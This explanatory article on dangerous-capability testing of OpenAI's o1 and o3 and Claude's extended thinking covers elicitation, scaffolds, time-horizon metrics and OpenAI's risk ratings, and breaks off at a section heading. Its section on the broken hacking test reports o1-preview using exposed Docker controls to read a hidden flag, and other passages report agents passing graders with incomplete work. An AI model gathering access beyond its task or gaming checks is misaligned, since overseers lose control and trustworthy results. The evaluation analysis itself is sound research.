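# Dangerous capability tests of OpenAI o1, o3 and Claude with extended thinking

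## What are dangerous capability tests, and why did reasoning models have to be tested again?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do things that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping someone make a weapon, breaking into computer systems or carrying out long projects without human help. AI developers run these tests before they release a model, and sometimes they let outside organisations run their own. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and Anthropic followed in February 2025. A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought, the text in which it works towards an answer, before it answers. Reinforcement learning, roughly, means scoring a model's attempts and adjusting the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Testers had designed their methods for models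 that answered almost immediately, so they had to find out which of those methods still worked on reasoning models.

In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) argued for this kind of testing when very little of it existed. They distinguished what a model can do from what it is inclined to do, and dangerous capability tests measure only the first. Their rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that its own aims go wrong. A tester who accepts this rule wants to know the most that a determined person could get out of the model, which may be much more than an ordinary user sees.

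### How a test runs

Some tests are sets of questions, such as multiple-choice questions on chemistry relevant to weapons. Tests of hacking and autonomous work are more complex. METR, a research nonprofit that assesses whether advanced AI systems could cause catastrophes, published a worked example of such testing using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released before the reasoning models.

METR used 77 tasks from 30 families. Each task gives the agent a goal and a virtual computer on which to pursue it. In one family, the agent has to get a pass phrase out of an executable file, which takes a person about three minutes. In another, it has to exploit a flaw in a small web application, which takes a person about seven hours.

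A language model only produces text, so it needs a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and lets it act in many steps. METR's scaffold sent the model a transcript of everything so far, extracted the next action from the reply, ran it, added the result to the transcript and repeated the process. The tools were a command line, Python and a way to submit an answer. Each run could use a limited number of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and ended with a score between 0 and 1.

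METR ran every task ten times and weighted the tasks so that each band of difficulty counted equally. Contractors with technical backgrounds attempted most of the tasks in the same environments, which gave a rough human baseline, with at most two people per task. The tasks were easier than real cybercrime, so a model that matched the contractors would not necessarily be dangerous. METR meant the tasks to track how abilities change from one model to the next.

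Most of the difficulty lies in an earlier step, elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, better scaffolds, repeated attempts or further training. METR's (2024) example protocol for testing autonomous abilities has four steps, starting with elicitation. The tester improves the agent on practice tasks, runs it on separate test tasks, scores the runs and combines the scores. Testers should also read the transcripts of failed runs, because many failures are spurious, meaning they have an easily fixed cause such as a badly formatted tool call. With GPT-4o, METR classified the main mistake in 152 failed runs and judged 78 of them spurious, while 68 seemed to reflect a real limit of the model. It then took ten failed runs in which the agent had jumped to an unsupported conclusion, replaced the faulty step with a newly sampled one and let each run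 continue. Four of the ten succeeded. Ten hand-picked runs are weak evidence of how large the effect is, but they are a reason to doubt that the raw score shows the model's limit.

### Two ways of scoring

Pass@k is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If every attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

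If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. This figure assumes that all the tasks are equally hard for the model. If it always solves one task in ten and never solves the other nine, it still averages 10% per attempt, but ten attempts don't raise its score. Evaluators therefore have to run the ten attempts to measure pass@10, because they can't calculate it from the single-attempt average.

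Giving a model many attempts at a task is a fair test if the person using it could tell which attempt succeeded. OpenAI (2024) gave o1-preview twelve attempts at each hacking challenge, according to the model's system card (the report a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards). That seems reasonable, since the aim is to recover a hidden string of text and an attacker would know at once which attempt had worked. A novice given twelve different laboratory protocols would have no such immediate way to tell which one works.

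The time horizon is METR's way of putting very different models on one scale. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, defined it as the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, at which a model succeeds half the time. They timed people on most of 170 tasks, which ranged from one second to 30 hours, ran each model about eight times per task, and fitted a logistic curve:

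p(success) = σ(β · (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the typical human time for the task (the geometric mean of the successful human attempts), h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the formula gives 50%, so a model with a two-hour horizon would fail about half of two-hour tasks and can't safely take over two-hour jobs. With β = 1 and natural logarithms, the formula reduces to h / (h + t), so a model with a one-hour horizon would succeed on 80% of fifteen-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. This is close to the results of Kwa and colleagues, who found that the horizon for 80% success was four to six times shorter than the horizon for 50%.

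The value of t depends heavily on who is timed. On a small set of METR's own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) also points out that some tasks are quick for people and hard for AI while others are the reverse, so human time does not fully measure difficulty. Kwa and colleagues trusted the trend across models more than the horizon of any one model.

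### Who ran the tests, and what hung on them

Besides METR, the main outside evaluators of the reasoning models are Apollo Research, the US AI Safety Institute and the UK AI Security Institute. Apollo specialises in testing for deception, especially scheming, which it defines broadly as an AI gaming the mechanisms meant to oversee it. The two institutes are government bodies. OpenAI (2025) reports in its o3 system card that both tested the model's cyber and biological abilities, and that the UK institute also tested its autonomy. Outside evaluators often test a checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training, which may differ from the version released to the public.

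Developers use the results to apply rules they have set for themselves. The version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework that applied to o1 rated each model low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and autonomy. OpenAI could deploy a model only if it rated medium or below once safeguards were in place, and could develop it further only if it rated high or below. Version 2, which OpenAI first used for o3 in April 2025, tracks three categories (biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement), and the main question for o3 was whether it reached the "High" threshold in any of them.

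Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commits the company not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, which the policy grades by AI Safety Level. The *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* describes how tests of a model's weapons, cyber and autonomous abilities determine which level it needs. To keep a model at level 2, Anthropic must be confident that the model is well short of the thresholds for level 3.

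Under both frameworks, testers must therefore show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Developers often pick a rule-out threshold, a score below which they conclude that the ability is absent. METR's 2024 protocol gave a threshold of one hour on an early form of the horizon measure, which it called very conservative. If the model scored below that, a substantial risk of catastrophe (above 0.1%) seemed unlikely.

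### Why a low score is a lower bound

If an agent solves a task without cheating, that shows it has the ability to do so. If it fails, the cause may be a lack of ability, or it may be the prompt, the tools, the token budget or a bug. The ability that matters for safety is the best result anyone could get from the model with any feasible method. Testers try only a few methods and report the best result, so the model's true ability is at least as high as the measured one, and the test alone does not show how much higher it is.

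Limiting the length of a model's answers can greatly lower its score. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which one model took the same mathematics test twice, with the same prompts and scoring. It scored 0.08% when its answers were limited to eight tokens and 93.18% when the limit was 1,024. No competent tester would deliberately set an eight-token limit, but milder versions of this mistake are easy to make and much harder to spot.

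Safety training also hides ability, because a model that refuses a dangerous question scores zero on it even if it knows the answer. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) reduces this problem by using chemistry questions mild enough that models almost never refuse them, but still treats the results as a lower bound on what the version without safeguards could do.

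The bound has exceptions. A model may have memorised the solutions, or it may engage in reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task as intended. A tester who excuses failures as spurious may also excuse some real ones. METR's *Resources* page warns that its elicitation guidelines can produce errors in both directions. A careful tester can look for these problems in the transcripts of successful runs, but finding an ability that never appeared in any run requires different work.

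A tester can conclude from a low score that a model cannot do a task only if nobody else would get much better results from it. Under METR's protocol, testers consider whether another team could "rapidly and predictably improve" the model's performance on the test tasks. They judge this from experience with similar models, but in September 2024 nobody outside OpenAI had much experience with a model like o1.

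### What the reasoning models changed

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, on 12 September 2024, and the full o1 that December. People had been prompting language models to reason step by step for years. OpenAI's new step was to train the model to do this well by catching its own mistakes, breaking hard steps into easier ones and dropping an approach that was failing. According to *o1 a technical primer*, an explainer on the Alignment Forum, o1 learned to search within its chain of thought and runs no separate search program. OpenAI showed users only a summary of the chain of thought.

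OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1's accuracy rose steadily both with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent thinking on each problem. On a hard American school mathematics exam, o1 solved 74% of problems with one sample per problem, 83% when its answer was the most common one among 64 samples, and 93% when a learned scoring function selected the answer from 1,000 samples. For GPT-4o, using the most common answer among 64 samples raised the score only from 9% to 13%.

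Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025) explains that extended thinking is a mode of the same model, which users can switch on or off, and that developers can set how many tokens the model may use for it. Accuracy on mathematics questions rose roughly with the logarithm of that number, so each doubling raised accuracy by about the same amount. Anthropic also made the thinking visible. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, could search the web or run Python in the middle of its reasoning. Previously, testers' scaffolds had to supply this alternation between reasoning and tool use.

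This undermined the assumption that one set of weights has one level of ability. Testers could always give a model more tokens or more attempts, but according to *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026), extra computation at answering time did little for earlier models, and reinforcement learning changed that. METR had likewise found that GPT-4o agents were worse than people at turning a bigger budget into better results. Testing with a modest fixed budget was therefore a tolerable shortcut for GPT-4o, but it could hide most of the abilities testers were looking for in o1.

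In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) suggested treating each tenfold increase in the computation used to answer as worth about a fivefold increase (0.7 orders of magnitude) in training computation. By that rule, a model trained with 10^24 calculations and run with 10,000 times the usual computation per answer would perform like one trained with nearly 10^27. Ord warned against relying too heavily on the formula, since the gains vary by task and many techniques plateau. If it is even roughly right, a developer could test a model at one computation budget, find it safe, and later see it perform like a model from a higher tier without any retraining.

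Later work supports this. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to twelve models on seven benchmarks. On the five main benchmarks, they used token budgets ten to a thousand times larger than usual. Scores in several fields, including cybersecurity, kept rising well past the usual stopping point, though some benchmarks gained much less. Newer models tended to benefit more from the large budgets, so a fixed budget can understate ability by more with each generation. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately kept their methods simple, so even their high scores are lower bounds on what the models can do.

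### Should the old tests carry over?

Arguably, none of this should matter much to a well-designed test. Such a test uses only a model's inputs and outputs, so it requires no knowledge of how the model is built and should work on a new kind of model. For example, testers can check whether a program breaks into a server without knowing how its commands were produced. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) listed consistent application across models as a feature of good evaluations. The time horizon seems to be a success of this approach, since Kwa and colleagues used it to compare models from GPT-2 in 2019 to o3 in 2025.

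The opposing view is that a new kind of model needs new elicitation methods, and that without them a test measures how well the model suits the tester's old tools. Shevlane and colleagues recalled that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to write out a chain of thought could greatly improve its performance. Any test run in those months would have missed the improvement, even if its tasks were sound. METR's protocol also acknowledged that writing generic tests in advance is harder than tailoring them to a particular model's strengths and weaknesses. Reasoning models raised two specific concerns. A scaffold that prompts an older model to plan may get in the way of a model that already plans. And where a developer hides the chain of thought, a tester has less evidence for deciding whether a failure was spurious.

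Both sides can accept that a tester doesn't need to know how a model was built to design the tasks and scoring rules, but they disagree about whether the tester needs to know this to interpret a failure. METR ran into this problem in late August 2024, when OpenAI gave it early access to o1-preview.

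## What did METR find when it tested o1-preview and o1?

METR spent two weeks testing OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, just before their release in September 2024. It also tested a version of o1 before that model's release in December. In METR's standard scaffold, o1-preview and o1 both scored below Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model without an extended thinking mode. After METR adapted the scaffold, o1-preview matched Claude's score and o1 exceeded it. METR could not say how much another round of adaptation would have raised the scores.

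### Models, tasks and human comparisons

According to OpenAI's *o1 system card*, METR first received an early version of o1-preview, then o1-mini, and got o1-preview itself only six days before testing ended. In the second round, OpenAI supplied an earlier checkpoint of o1, so METR's scores from that round are for a model the public never used.

The first round used 77 tasks, as many as METR had given GPT-4o. METR later dropped one because of a scoring error and reused the other 76 to test DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model (METR, *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results*, 2025). The GPT-4o tasks ranged from looking up a fact on Wikipedia, which takes a person about a minute, to removing near-duplicates from a large collection of text, which takes about 23 hours. In one family of tasks, METR told the agent to make sure a value was written to a file after the agent's own process had stopped, while a hostile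 script tried to prevent this. This took people almost two hours.

METR compared the agents with people it had hired, most of whom first had to pass a qualifying task in software engineering, AI research or cybersecurity. These people could browse the web but couldn't use language models. When METR reused the tasks to test DeepSeek-V3, it estimated the human times for twelve of them in other ways because none of these people had the required expertise.

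METR also gave o1-preview seven AI research tasks. Kwa and colleagues list seven such tasks as the original set in RE-Bench, METR's benchmark of AI research engineering. In one, the agent gets a language model whose embeddings (the numerical codes for its words) are in the wrong order, and has to restore as much of the model's performance as it can. In another, the agent has to build a text-predicting model without division or exponentiation. A score of 0 matches the starting code, and 1 matches a solution that an expert spent far more than eight hours on. METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts from 61 people with professional experience in machine learning, who averaged 0.64. Unlike the people who attempted the general tasks, they could use language models, which may have raised their scores.

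### Why the first scores were low

In a basic scaffold, o1-preview and o1-mini struggled to use tools and to respond sensibly to their output. Yet they seemed better than publicly available models at writing code in one go, making a sensible plan and suggesting corrections to someone else's work. OpenAI published both observations, which together suggest that the models could often work out what to do but failed at the mechanics of doing it.

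Formatting may have caused part of the trouble. A language model uses a tool by writing a command in a form that the scaffold recognises. Kwa and colleagues give an example from a version of GPT-3. Their scaffold required the tool's name in angle brackets before and after each command, but the model wrote the name followed by a single bracket, so the scaffold found no command to run. A model trained on one format can make mistakes in another even if it has chosen the right command. METR did not know which formats OpenAI had used to train o1, so it could not match them.

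In the first round, METR worked around the problem by building agents in which o1-preview or o1-mini advised other models. These agents performed about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did in the standard scaffold. Because the score reflects a combination of models, it is weaker evidence of what o1-preview could do by itself. But METR wanted to know what someone could build with o1-preview, and that person could combine it with other models.

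The results on AI research were less impressive. The adapted o1-preview agent made real progress on two of the seven tasks and did somewhat worse than the best public model. OpenAI called the comparison imprecise because METR's connection to the model had speed problems. The tasks have a time limit, so an agent that waits longer for each reply can run fewer experiments, which lowers its score even if its ideas are just as good.

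After the first round, METR said the models did not outperform the best public model it had evaluated, but that it could not confidently put an upper limit on their abilities.

### Choosing among six options

For o1 the main change was to have the model consider several actions before taking one. Kwa and colleagues describe the scaffold they used for o1, called Triframe, which fits OpenAI's brief description of METR's tailored scaffold. At each step, the model

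- writes one plan for what to do next,
- writes three possible commands that follow the plan and three that ignore it, for variety, and
- rates each of the six commands twice, on a scale from −2 to 2.

The scaffold then runs the command with the highest average rating. In METR's standard scaffold, the model writes only one command, and the scaffold runs it immediately.

This can help a lot because small chances of error add up over a long task. Suppose an agent needs 30 steps to finish a task and has a 5% chance of ruining the attempt at each step. It finishes only about 21% of the time (0.95^30). If choosing among six options cuts the chance of a ruinous step to 1%, the same model finishes about 74% of the time, more than three times as often.

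The method works only if a model is better at spotting a bad command than at avoiding one. METR had some evidence for this from its work on GPT-4o, where it showed GPT-4 Turbo, a weaker model, 20 cases in which an agent drew a conclusion that its reasoning did not support. GPT-4 Turbo recognised the error every time. But all 20 cases contained the error, so they don't show how often it would have rejected a sound step.

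With the simple scaffold, o1 did worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI reported that o1 with the tailored scaffold did better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the simple one, and about as well as people who had two hours for each attempt. The comparison is uneven because only o1 used the tailored scaffold. But in the first round, METR also tried the changes it made for o1-preview on other models, and found smaller and mixed effects. Claude might have improved with a scaffold tailored to it, but probably not as much as o1 did.

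Ordinary language models can need this kind of help too. METR found that DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, also did much better in Triframe than in the simple scaffold. METR's explanation was that DeepSeek seemed not to have trained V3 to act as an agent. The same may well be true of o1-preview and the early o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason but which had not yet learned to work with METR's tools. If so, their low first scores came less from the long chain of thought than from a lack of training as agents.

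### What "two hours" means

METR had earlier put GPT-4o at the level of people with 30 minutes per task, so two hours looks like a large jump, but both figures are rough. For the GPT-4o evaluation, METR paid people by the hour to finish each task, recorded how long they took, and estimated the human levels from these attempts. Times for the same task varied widely between people, and METR warned of large error bars.

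The two-hour figure measures something different from o1's time horizon, which Kwa and colleagues later put at about 39 minutes, so the lower number is not a revision of the higher one. The two-hour figure compares o1's score on the whole suite with the score people would get if they had two hours per task. People with two hours fail many tasks, including some that others finish sooner. When Kwa and colleagues applied the horizon formula to people paid to spend up to eight hours on a task, they got a horizon of only about an hour and a half. They thought this was too low, because the pay scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or give up. Still, it shows that an agent can match people who have two hours per task without having a two-hour horizon. The tasks had also changed between the two measurements.

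### Why METR did not treat the score as a ceiling

OpenAI published four reasons METR gave for thinking that better scaffolding or further training could take o1 well past this score.

METR's first attempts at tailoring the scaffold produced a large improvement, so at least some further changes would probably have helped too.

METR estimated that around 70% of o1's failures looked spurious even in the tailored scaffold, including cases where the model failed to use its tools correctly. The share had been about half for GPT-4o.

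METR also lacked information about how OpenAI had trained the model, including the tool formats. An outside developer might lack this information too, but OpenAI had it, and so would anyone OpenAI later explained the formats to.

Finally, o1 solved a reasoning task that METR had never seen a public model solve. The agent sees a grid of ones and zeros that changes over time according to hidden rules, and has to work out the rules with as few experiments as possible. Tasks of this kind take people a little over an hour on average. We can't infer much about o1's reliability from one success, but it does show that o1 could do something its overall score didn't indicate.

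METR had been more confident about GPT-4o, although this sort of argument can always be made, since no tester can try every scaffold. It admitted then that its elicitation was limited and that many failures looked fixable, but said it knew of no change that could be made in a few hours and would substantially improve the score. With o1-preview, a few days of work had already brought substantial gains. METR's test of GPT-4o therefore came much closer than its tests of o1-preview and o1 to meeting the condition in its protocol that no other team could quickly do better.

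METR questioned how much a low score could rule out. Its findings don't mean that o1 was dangerous, since the tasks were easier than real cybercrime.

### How much would fixing the failures add?

The 70% figure invites an alarming calculation. If s is the share of attempts that succeed, q the share of failures that are spurious, and r the share of those spurious failures that turn into successes after someone fixes the problem, then

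new success rate = s + (1 − s) · q · r

Take a hypothetical model that succeeds in 40% of its attempts, so that 60% fail. If 70% of the failures are spurious and fixing them turns every one into a success, r is 1 and the new rate is 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.82. The model goes from failing most of its attempts to succeeding in 82% of them, without learning anything new. (The 40% is an invented figure, not o1's score.)

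After OpenAI published the system card, a METR staff member replied to a commentator who had reasoned along these lines and suggested that tool-format problems would be very easy to fix. The staff member agreed that o1 was very capable and that its abilities were hard to bound, but explained that METR used "spurious" broadly and that the category included many problems that small changes to the scaffold would probably not solve. The staff member estimated that, in experiments with earlier models, about half of the failures METR had called spurious could be fixed with a little effort.

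If half of the spurious failures become successes, r is 0.5 and the hypothetical model reaches 61%, compared with 82% in the first calculation. That is still a big improvement, but half as large.

Another reason to expect r to be well below 1 is that an agent that gets past one mistake may make a different one later. Of the six GPT-4o runs that still failed after METR repaired them by hand, three failed because the agent began repeating the same action, or slight variations of it, until its token budget ran out. If r were 0.4, the share of repaired GPT-4o runs that succeeded, the hypothetical model would reach about 57%.

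A reader could fairly give these percentages little weight for o1 itself, since the underlying numbers come from other models and small samples. They are more useful for seeing which assumption matters. A developer can learn little from the share of failures that METR labelled spurious until someone also measures how many of those failures turn into successes after a fix. That requires making the fixes, which is slow and hard to fit into the weeks before a release.

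The calculation can also err in the other direction, because it assumes that every "real" failure stays a failure, when further training might remove some of those too. The staff member added that developers had substantially improved o1-preview's coding after its release with scaffolds such as AIDE, and personally expected comparable gains for o1. The staff member suggested giving testers an advantage over later users, such as a version of the model without refusal training or permission to train it a little further. If testers still get low scores with such an advantage, it is more reasonable to think that ordinary users will too.

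### What METR's later work added

Kwa and colleagues read 32 failed runs by o1 and 31 by a November 2023 version of GPT-4, and sorted the failures by type.

| Type of failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating actions that had failed | 12 | 2 |
| Giving up early or submitting unchecked work | 8 | 16 |
| Faulty reasoning or mental arithmetic | 6 | 7 |
| Poor plan or choice of tool | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

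o1 had largely stopped getting stuck in loops, but half of its failures came from quitting too soon. Some of these runs might have succeeded with a scaffold that made the agent check its work before submitting. In others, the task may have been too hard for o1, since it solved more of the tasks than GPT-4 did and its remaining failures were on harder ones.

A long chain of thought may add little to this kind of work. In METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025), DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 had a time horizon of about 35 minutes, slightly better than o1-preview, while DeepSeek's V3, which lacks the reasoning training, had about 33. METR found this striking because R1 beat V3 by a wide margin on some programming benchmarks. On the AI research tasks, R1 needed a budget of 16 hours to do roughly as well as o1 did with one hour. However, METR had spent less than a week improving R1's scaffold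 and thought that training R1 to act as an agent could help considerably. The small gap between R1 and V3 may therefore partly reflect the same problem METR had met with o1.

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argued that even good testing just before release comes too late for some risks, because someone could steal a model, or a company's own staff could misuse it, before it is released. METR still considered tests before release likely to be necessary, but wanted developers to test for dangerous abilities earlier, at the latest before wide use inside the company. Earlier testing would also have eased METR's difficulty with o1 by leaving more time to find out how a new kind of model works.

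As models improved, METR's suite ran short of hard tasks. In January 2026, METR expanded it from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, though it had measured human times for only five of the 31 (METR 2026). For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the new tasks lowered the top of the error range on the time horizon from more than four times the central estimate to a little over twice. This range accounts for chance variation in which tasks and runs are sampled, but not for the possibility that a better scaffold would raise the score, which was METR's main worry about o1.

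## What did OpenAI's own tests of its reasoning models show?

OpenAI knew which tool formats it had used in training and METR did not, so OpenAI's own tests should have come closer to the models' limits. But OpenAI also had trouble with tools, and on several tests o1 scored below its early version, o1-preview. A likely reason is that OpenAI tested a version of o1 that followed instructions less well than the one it released. From o1-preview in September 2024 to o3 in April 2025, OpenAI rated none of its reasoning models High in any category, but it described its results as a lower bound on what the models could do.

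### The risk levels

OpenAI uses "indicator" tests, whose results point to a possible risk level in each category. Its Safety Advisory Group reviews the results, looks more closely when a score reaches or approaches a threshold, and then decides on a level. In January 2025, between the releases of o1 and o3, OpenAI (2025) published a system card for o3-mini, a smaller and faster reasoning model. The levels were as follows.

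| Model | Cybersecurity | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Persuasion | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview and o1-mini | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| o1 | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| o3-mini | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| o3 | Below High | Below High (biological and chemical only) | Not tracked | Below High (AI self-improvement) |

The last row looks different because o3 came under the second version of the framework.

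o1's Medium rating on weapons meant that it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI considered this risk limited because such experts already know a great deal. It said that o1 did not enable non-experts to create biological threats, because they would still lack hands-on laboratory skills. OpenAI was less sure about nuclear weapons because it had used no classified information and so could not assess some of the steps in making one.

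OpenAI rated o1 a medium risk for persuasion, meaning that it wrote about as persuasively as people do. OpenAI had o1 reply to posts from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. Human graders rated o1's reply more persuasive than a randomly chosen human reply roughly 80–90% of the time. OpenAI would have counted a result above 95% as clearly superhuman.

### Testing before and after safety training

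OpenAI tested two versions of each model. The "pre-mitigation" version is for research only and lacks the safety training that teaches the released model, or "post-mitigation" version, to refuse dangerous requests. For o3-mini, OpenAI said it actively trained the pre-mitigation version to be helpful even when a request was unsafe. By the time of o3, it called this version "helpful-only".

OpenAI asked 46 biology experts to compare o1's answers with good answers from human experts on long questions about creating biological threats. The reviewers preferred the pre-mitigation model's answer 75% of the time for accuracy and 80% of the time for how easy it would be to carry out in a laboratory. OpenAI gave no overall figures for the post-mitigation models because they consistently refused some of the questions. Someone who finds a way around the refusals gets something closer to the pre-mitigation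 model. The Safety Advisory Group gave both versions the same risk levels as a precaution.

The post-mitigation version can be the more capable of the two, though, because the versions also differ in other training. In SWE-bench Verified, one of OpenAI's autonomy tests, a model has to fix real problems in public software projects, and hidden tests check the fixes. OpenAI reported 38.4% for the pre-mitigation o1-preview and 28.4% for a nearly finished post-mitigation version, but the final post-mitigation version scored 41.4%. To find the most a model can do, a tester has to run both versions and take the higher score.

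Refusals can also lower scores on harmless tasks. In one of the autonomy tasks, the post-mitigation o1-preview often refused to write its own version of OpenAI's programming interface.

OpenAI said it used custom training, scaffolding and prompting "where relevant" to bring out the models' abilities. It described the scaffolding in more detail than the training. In the hacking tests, a model could use a version of Linux that comes with hacking tools, for up to 60 rounds per attempt. In the machine-learning competitions, it had a graphics processor and 24 hours, or up to 100 hours in some experiments. For tasks in a web browser, OpenAI used its own software and software from Ranger, an outside testing company.

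Even so, OpenAI wrote in the o1 card that its results "should still be seen as a lower bound", because more elicitation could bring out further abilities. The tests with people also gave a lower bound, since someone who used a model for months might learn to get more out of it than an expert could in a week. OpenAI repeated the warning for o3-mini and o3.

### How o1-preview got round a broken hacking test

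Some of OpenAI's scores could also have been too high. In one hacking challenge, the pre-mitigation o1-preview was supposed to break into a program running on another machine. A bug kept that machine from starting, so the challenge should have been impossible.

According to OpenAI, the model could not connect, so it scanned the network for the missing machine. It found instead that a configuration mistake had exposed the controls of Docker, the software that ran each challenge in its own isolated container. The model used them to list the containers, found the broken one and briefly tried to repair it. When that failed, it started a new copy of the container with a command to print the hidden text, then read the text in the logs.

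OpenAI considered the behaviour benign and close to ordinary system administration. The test system's security did not depend on isolation between containers, and OpenAI said the system had remained secure. But it also saw key elements of power seeking, because the model gathered more access when its goal proved impossible and used that access to reach the goal in an unexpected way. OpenAI thought that better reasoning made such reward hacking more common.

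This run is hard to score. The model never exploited the flaw that the challenge was about, so counting the run as a success would overstate its skill at exploiting that kind of flaw. But it did find and exploit a badly configured system, which is a large part of what real attackers do.

Other results had a milder version of the problem. In September, most of o1-preview's and o1-mini's solutions to the professional challenges were shortcuts that the contest organisers had not foreseen. On the main autonomy tasks, the models sometimes passed the automatic grader, but OpenAI's staff read the transcripts and found that major parts of the work were missing. In several runs, the agent had set up an easier language model than the one the task required. OpenAI did not count these runs as passes. It reported no reward hacking by o1 in the hacking tests.

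### Why did o1 score below o1-preview?

OpenAI published these results for the post-mitigation versions in December 2024.

| Test | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| High-school hacking challenges, 12 attempts | 50% | 46% |
| Collegiate hacking challenges, 12 attempts | 25% | 13% |
| Professional hacking challenges, 12 attempts | 16% | 13% |
| SWE-bench Verified, average per attempt | 41.3% | 40.9% |
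| Machine-learning competitions, at least a bronze medal in 10 attempts | 37% | 24% |

The last test uses 75 past competitions from the website Kaggle, in which an agent has to design and train a machine-learning model. The pre-mitigation o1 scored 27%, slightly better than the post-mitigation version but ten percentage points below o1-preview.

Lack of tool support may have lowered both models' SWE-bench scores. o1 could not run code or edit files with tools, so OpenAI used Agentless, the best open-source scaffold available when it first set up the test. The model had five tries at writing a fix, and OpenAI averaged its score over the tries that produced a usable one, so some formatting failures did not lower the score. This is a reasonable way to test a model without tools, but being able to run the code, read the error message and try again is a big advantage. OpenAI thought better scaffolding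 or further training would probably raise o1's score.

OpenAI said the gap on the hacking tests was largely due to o1-preview being better at following instructions. The gap may not mean much anyway, because o1-preview's own scores had changed by more than that. In September, OpenAI reported that the final o1-preview solved 0% of the collegiate challenges and 7.3% of the professional ones. By December it had updated its methods, and the same model, with no further training, solved 25% and 16%. These scores therefore depend heavily on how the test is run.

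### Which o1 did OpenAI test?

OpenAI ran these tests on an earlier version of o1 than the one it released. In the original card, it called this version "near-final" and said that exact scores for the released model might vary, but it did not say what had changed. Readers who saw o1 score below o1-preview concluded that OpenAI had made the model worse. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon replied that the tests used an earlier checkpoint, which was worse at following instructions, and that the released o1 was better than o1-preview "in every meaningful way".

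OpenAI's defence was that the released model was more capable than the one it had tested. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, thought this made things worse, because OpenAI was supposed to find out whether o1 had dangerous abilities before releasing it. He also complained that OpenAI had not said which results, if any, applied to o1 pro, a version that uses more computation for each answer. He doubted that the scores were accurate even for the earlier checkpoint, because they seemed unreasonably low. He agreed with OpenAI that its results were a lower bound, but pointed out that judging a model safe requires an upper bound. Roon responded to the general complaint by saying that the tests are meant to certify that models are not dangerous, not to showcase their abilities.

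On 19 December, two weeks after the release, OpenAI added a section to the card confirming that the dangerous capability tests and the outside red teaming (attempts by experts to find risks) had used the near-final checkpoint. OpenAI said it had decided that the results still applied to the release because the base model was the same and the later changes were small improvements from further training, such as better following of formats and instructions.

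This is a decent argument for tests of knowledge, because getting better at following instructions does not teach a model more virology. The argument is much weaker for hacking and autonomous work, where a model has to issue correctly formatted commands dozens of times in a row. OpenAI had blamed o1's low hacking scores on poor instruction following, and it improved instruction following, among other things, after running the tests.

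OpenAI also had evidence of how much late training can matter. In September, OpenAI had published some scores for both the near-final and the final o1-preview:

| Test | Near-final o1-preview | Final o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| High-school hacking challenges | 26.7% | 43.0% |
| Professional hacking challenges | 2.5% | 7.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 28.4% | 41.4% |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | 73.1% | 81% |

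None of these gains changed o1-preview's risk levels. OpenAI could say this because it had tested the final model, but it published no such comparison for o1. A later figure suggests that o1 had improved too, since OpenAI's o3-mini card listed it at 48% on SWE-bench Verified, up from 40.9%. That card generally used the latest versions of models already in use, so part of the gain may come from an improved o1 that OpenAI launched on 17 December, which the o1 card did not cover either.

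Mowshowitz overstated his case in places. He assumed that OpenAI had also run its refusal and jailbreak tests on the wrong version, but according to the added section, those tests used the released model. He also guessed that METR had tested the final o1, but it had used an earlier checkpoint. His main complaint still holds for the dangerous capability tests.

Testing the right version would probably not have changed the decision to release o1. OpenAI's rules allowed it to deploy a model rated Medium. Mowshowitz thought o1 might deserve Medium in more categories, but he would have been surprised if it had turned out to be High. He was more worried that OpenAI could repeat the same mistakes with a stronger model and rate it Medium when it was really High.

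### Why was o3-mini the first to reach Medium on autonomy?

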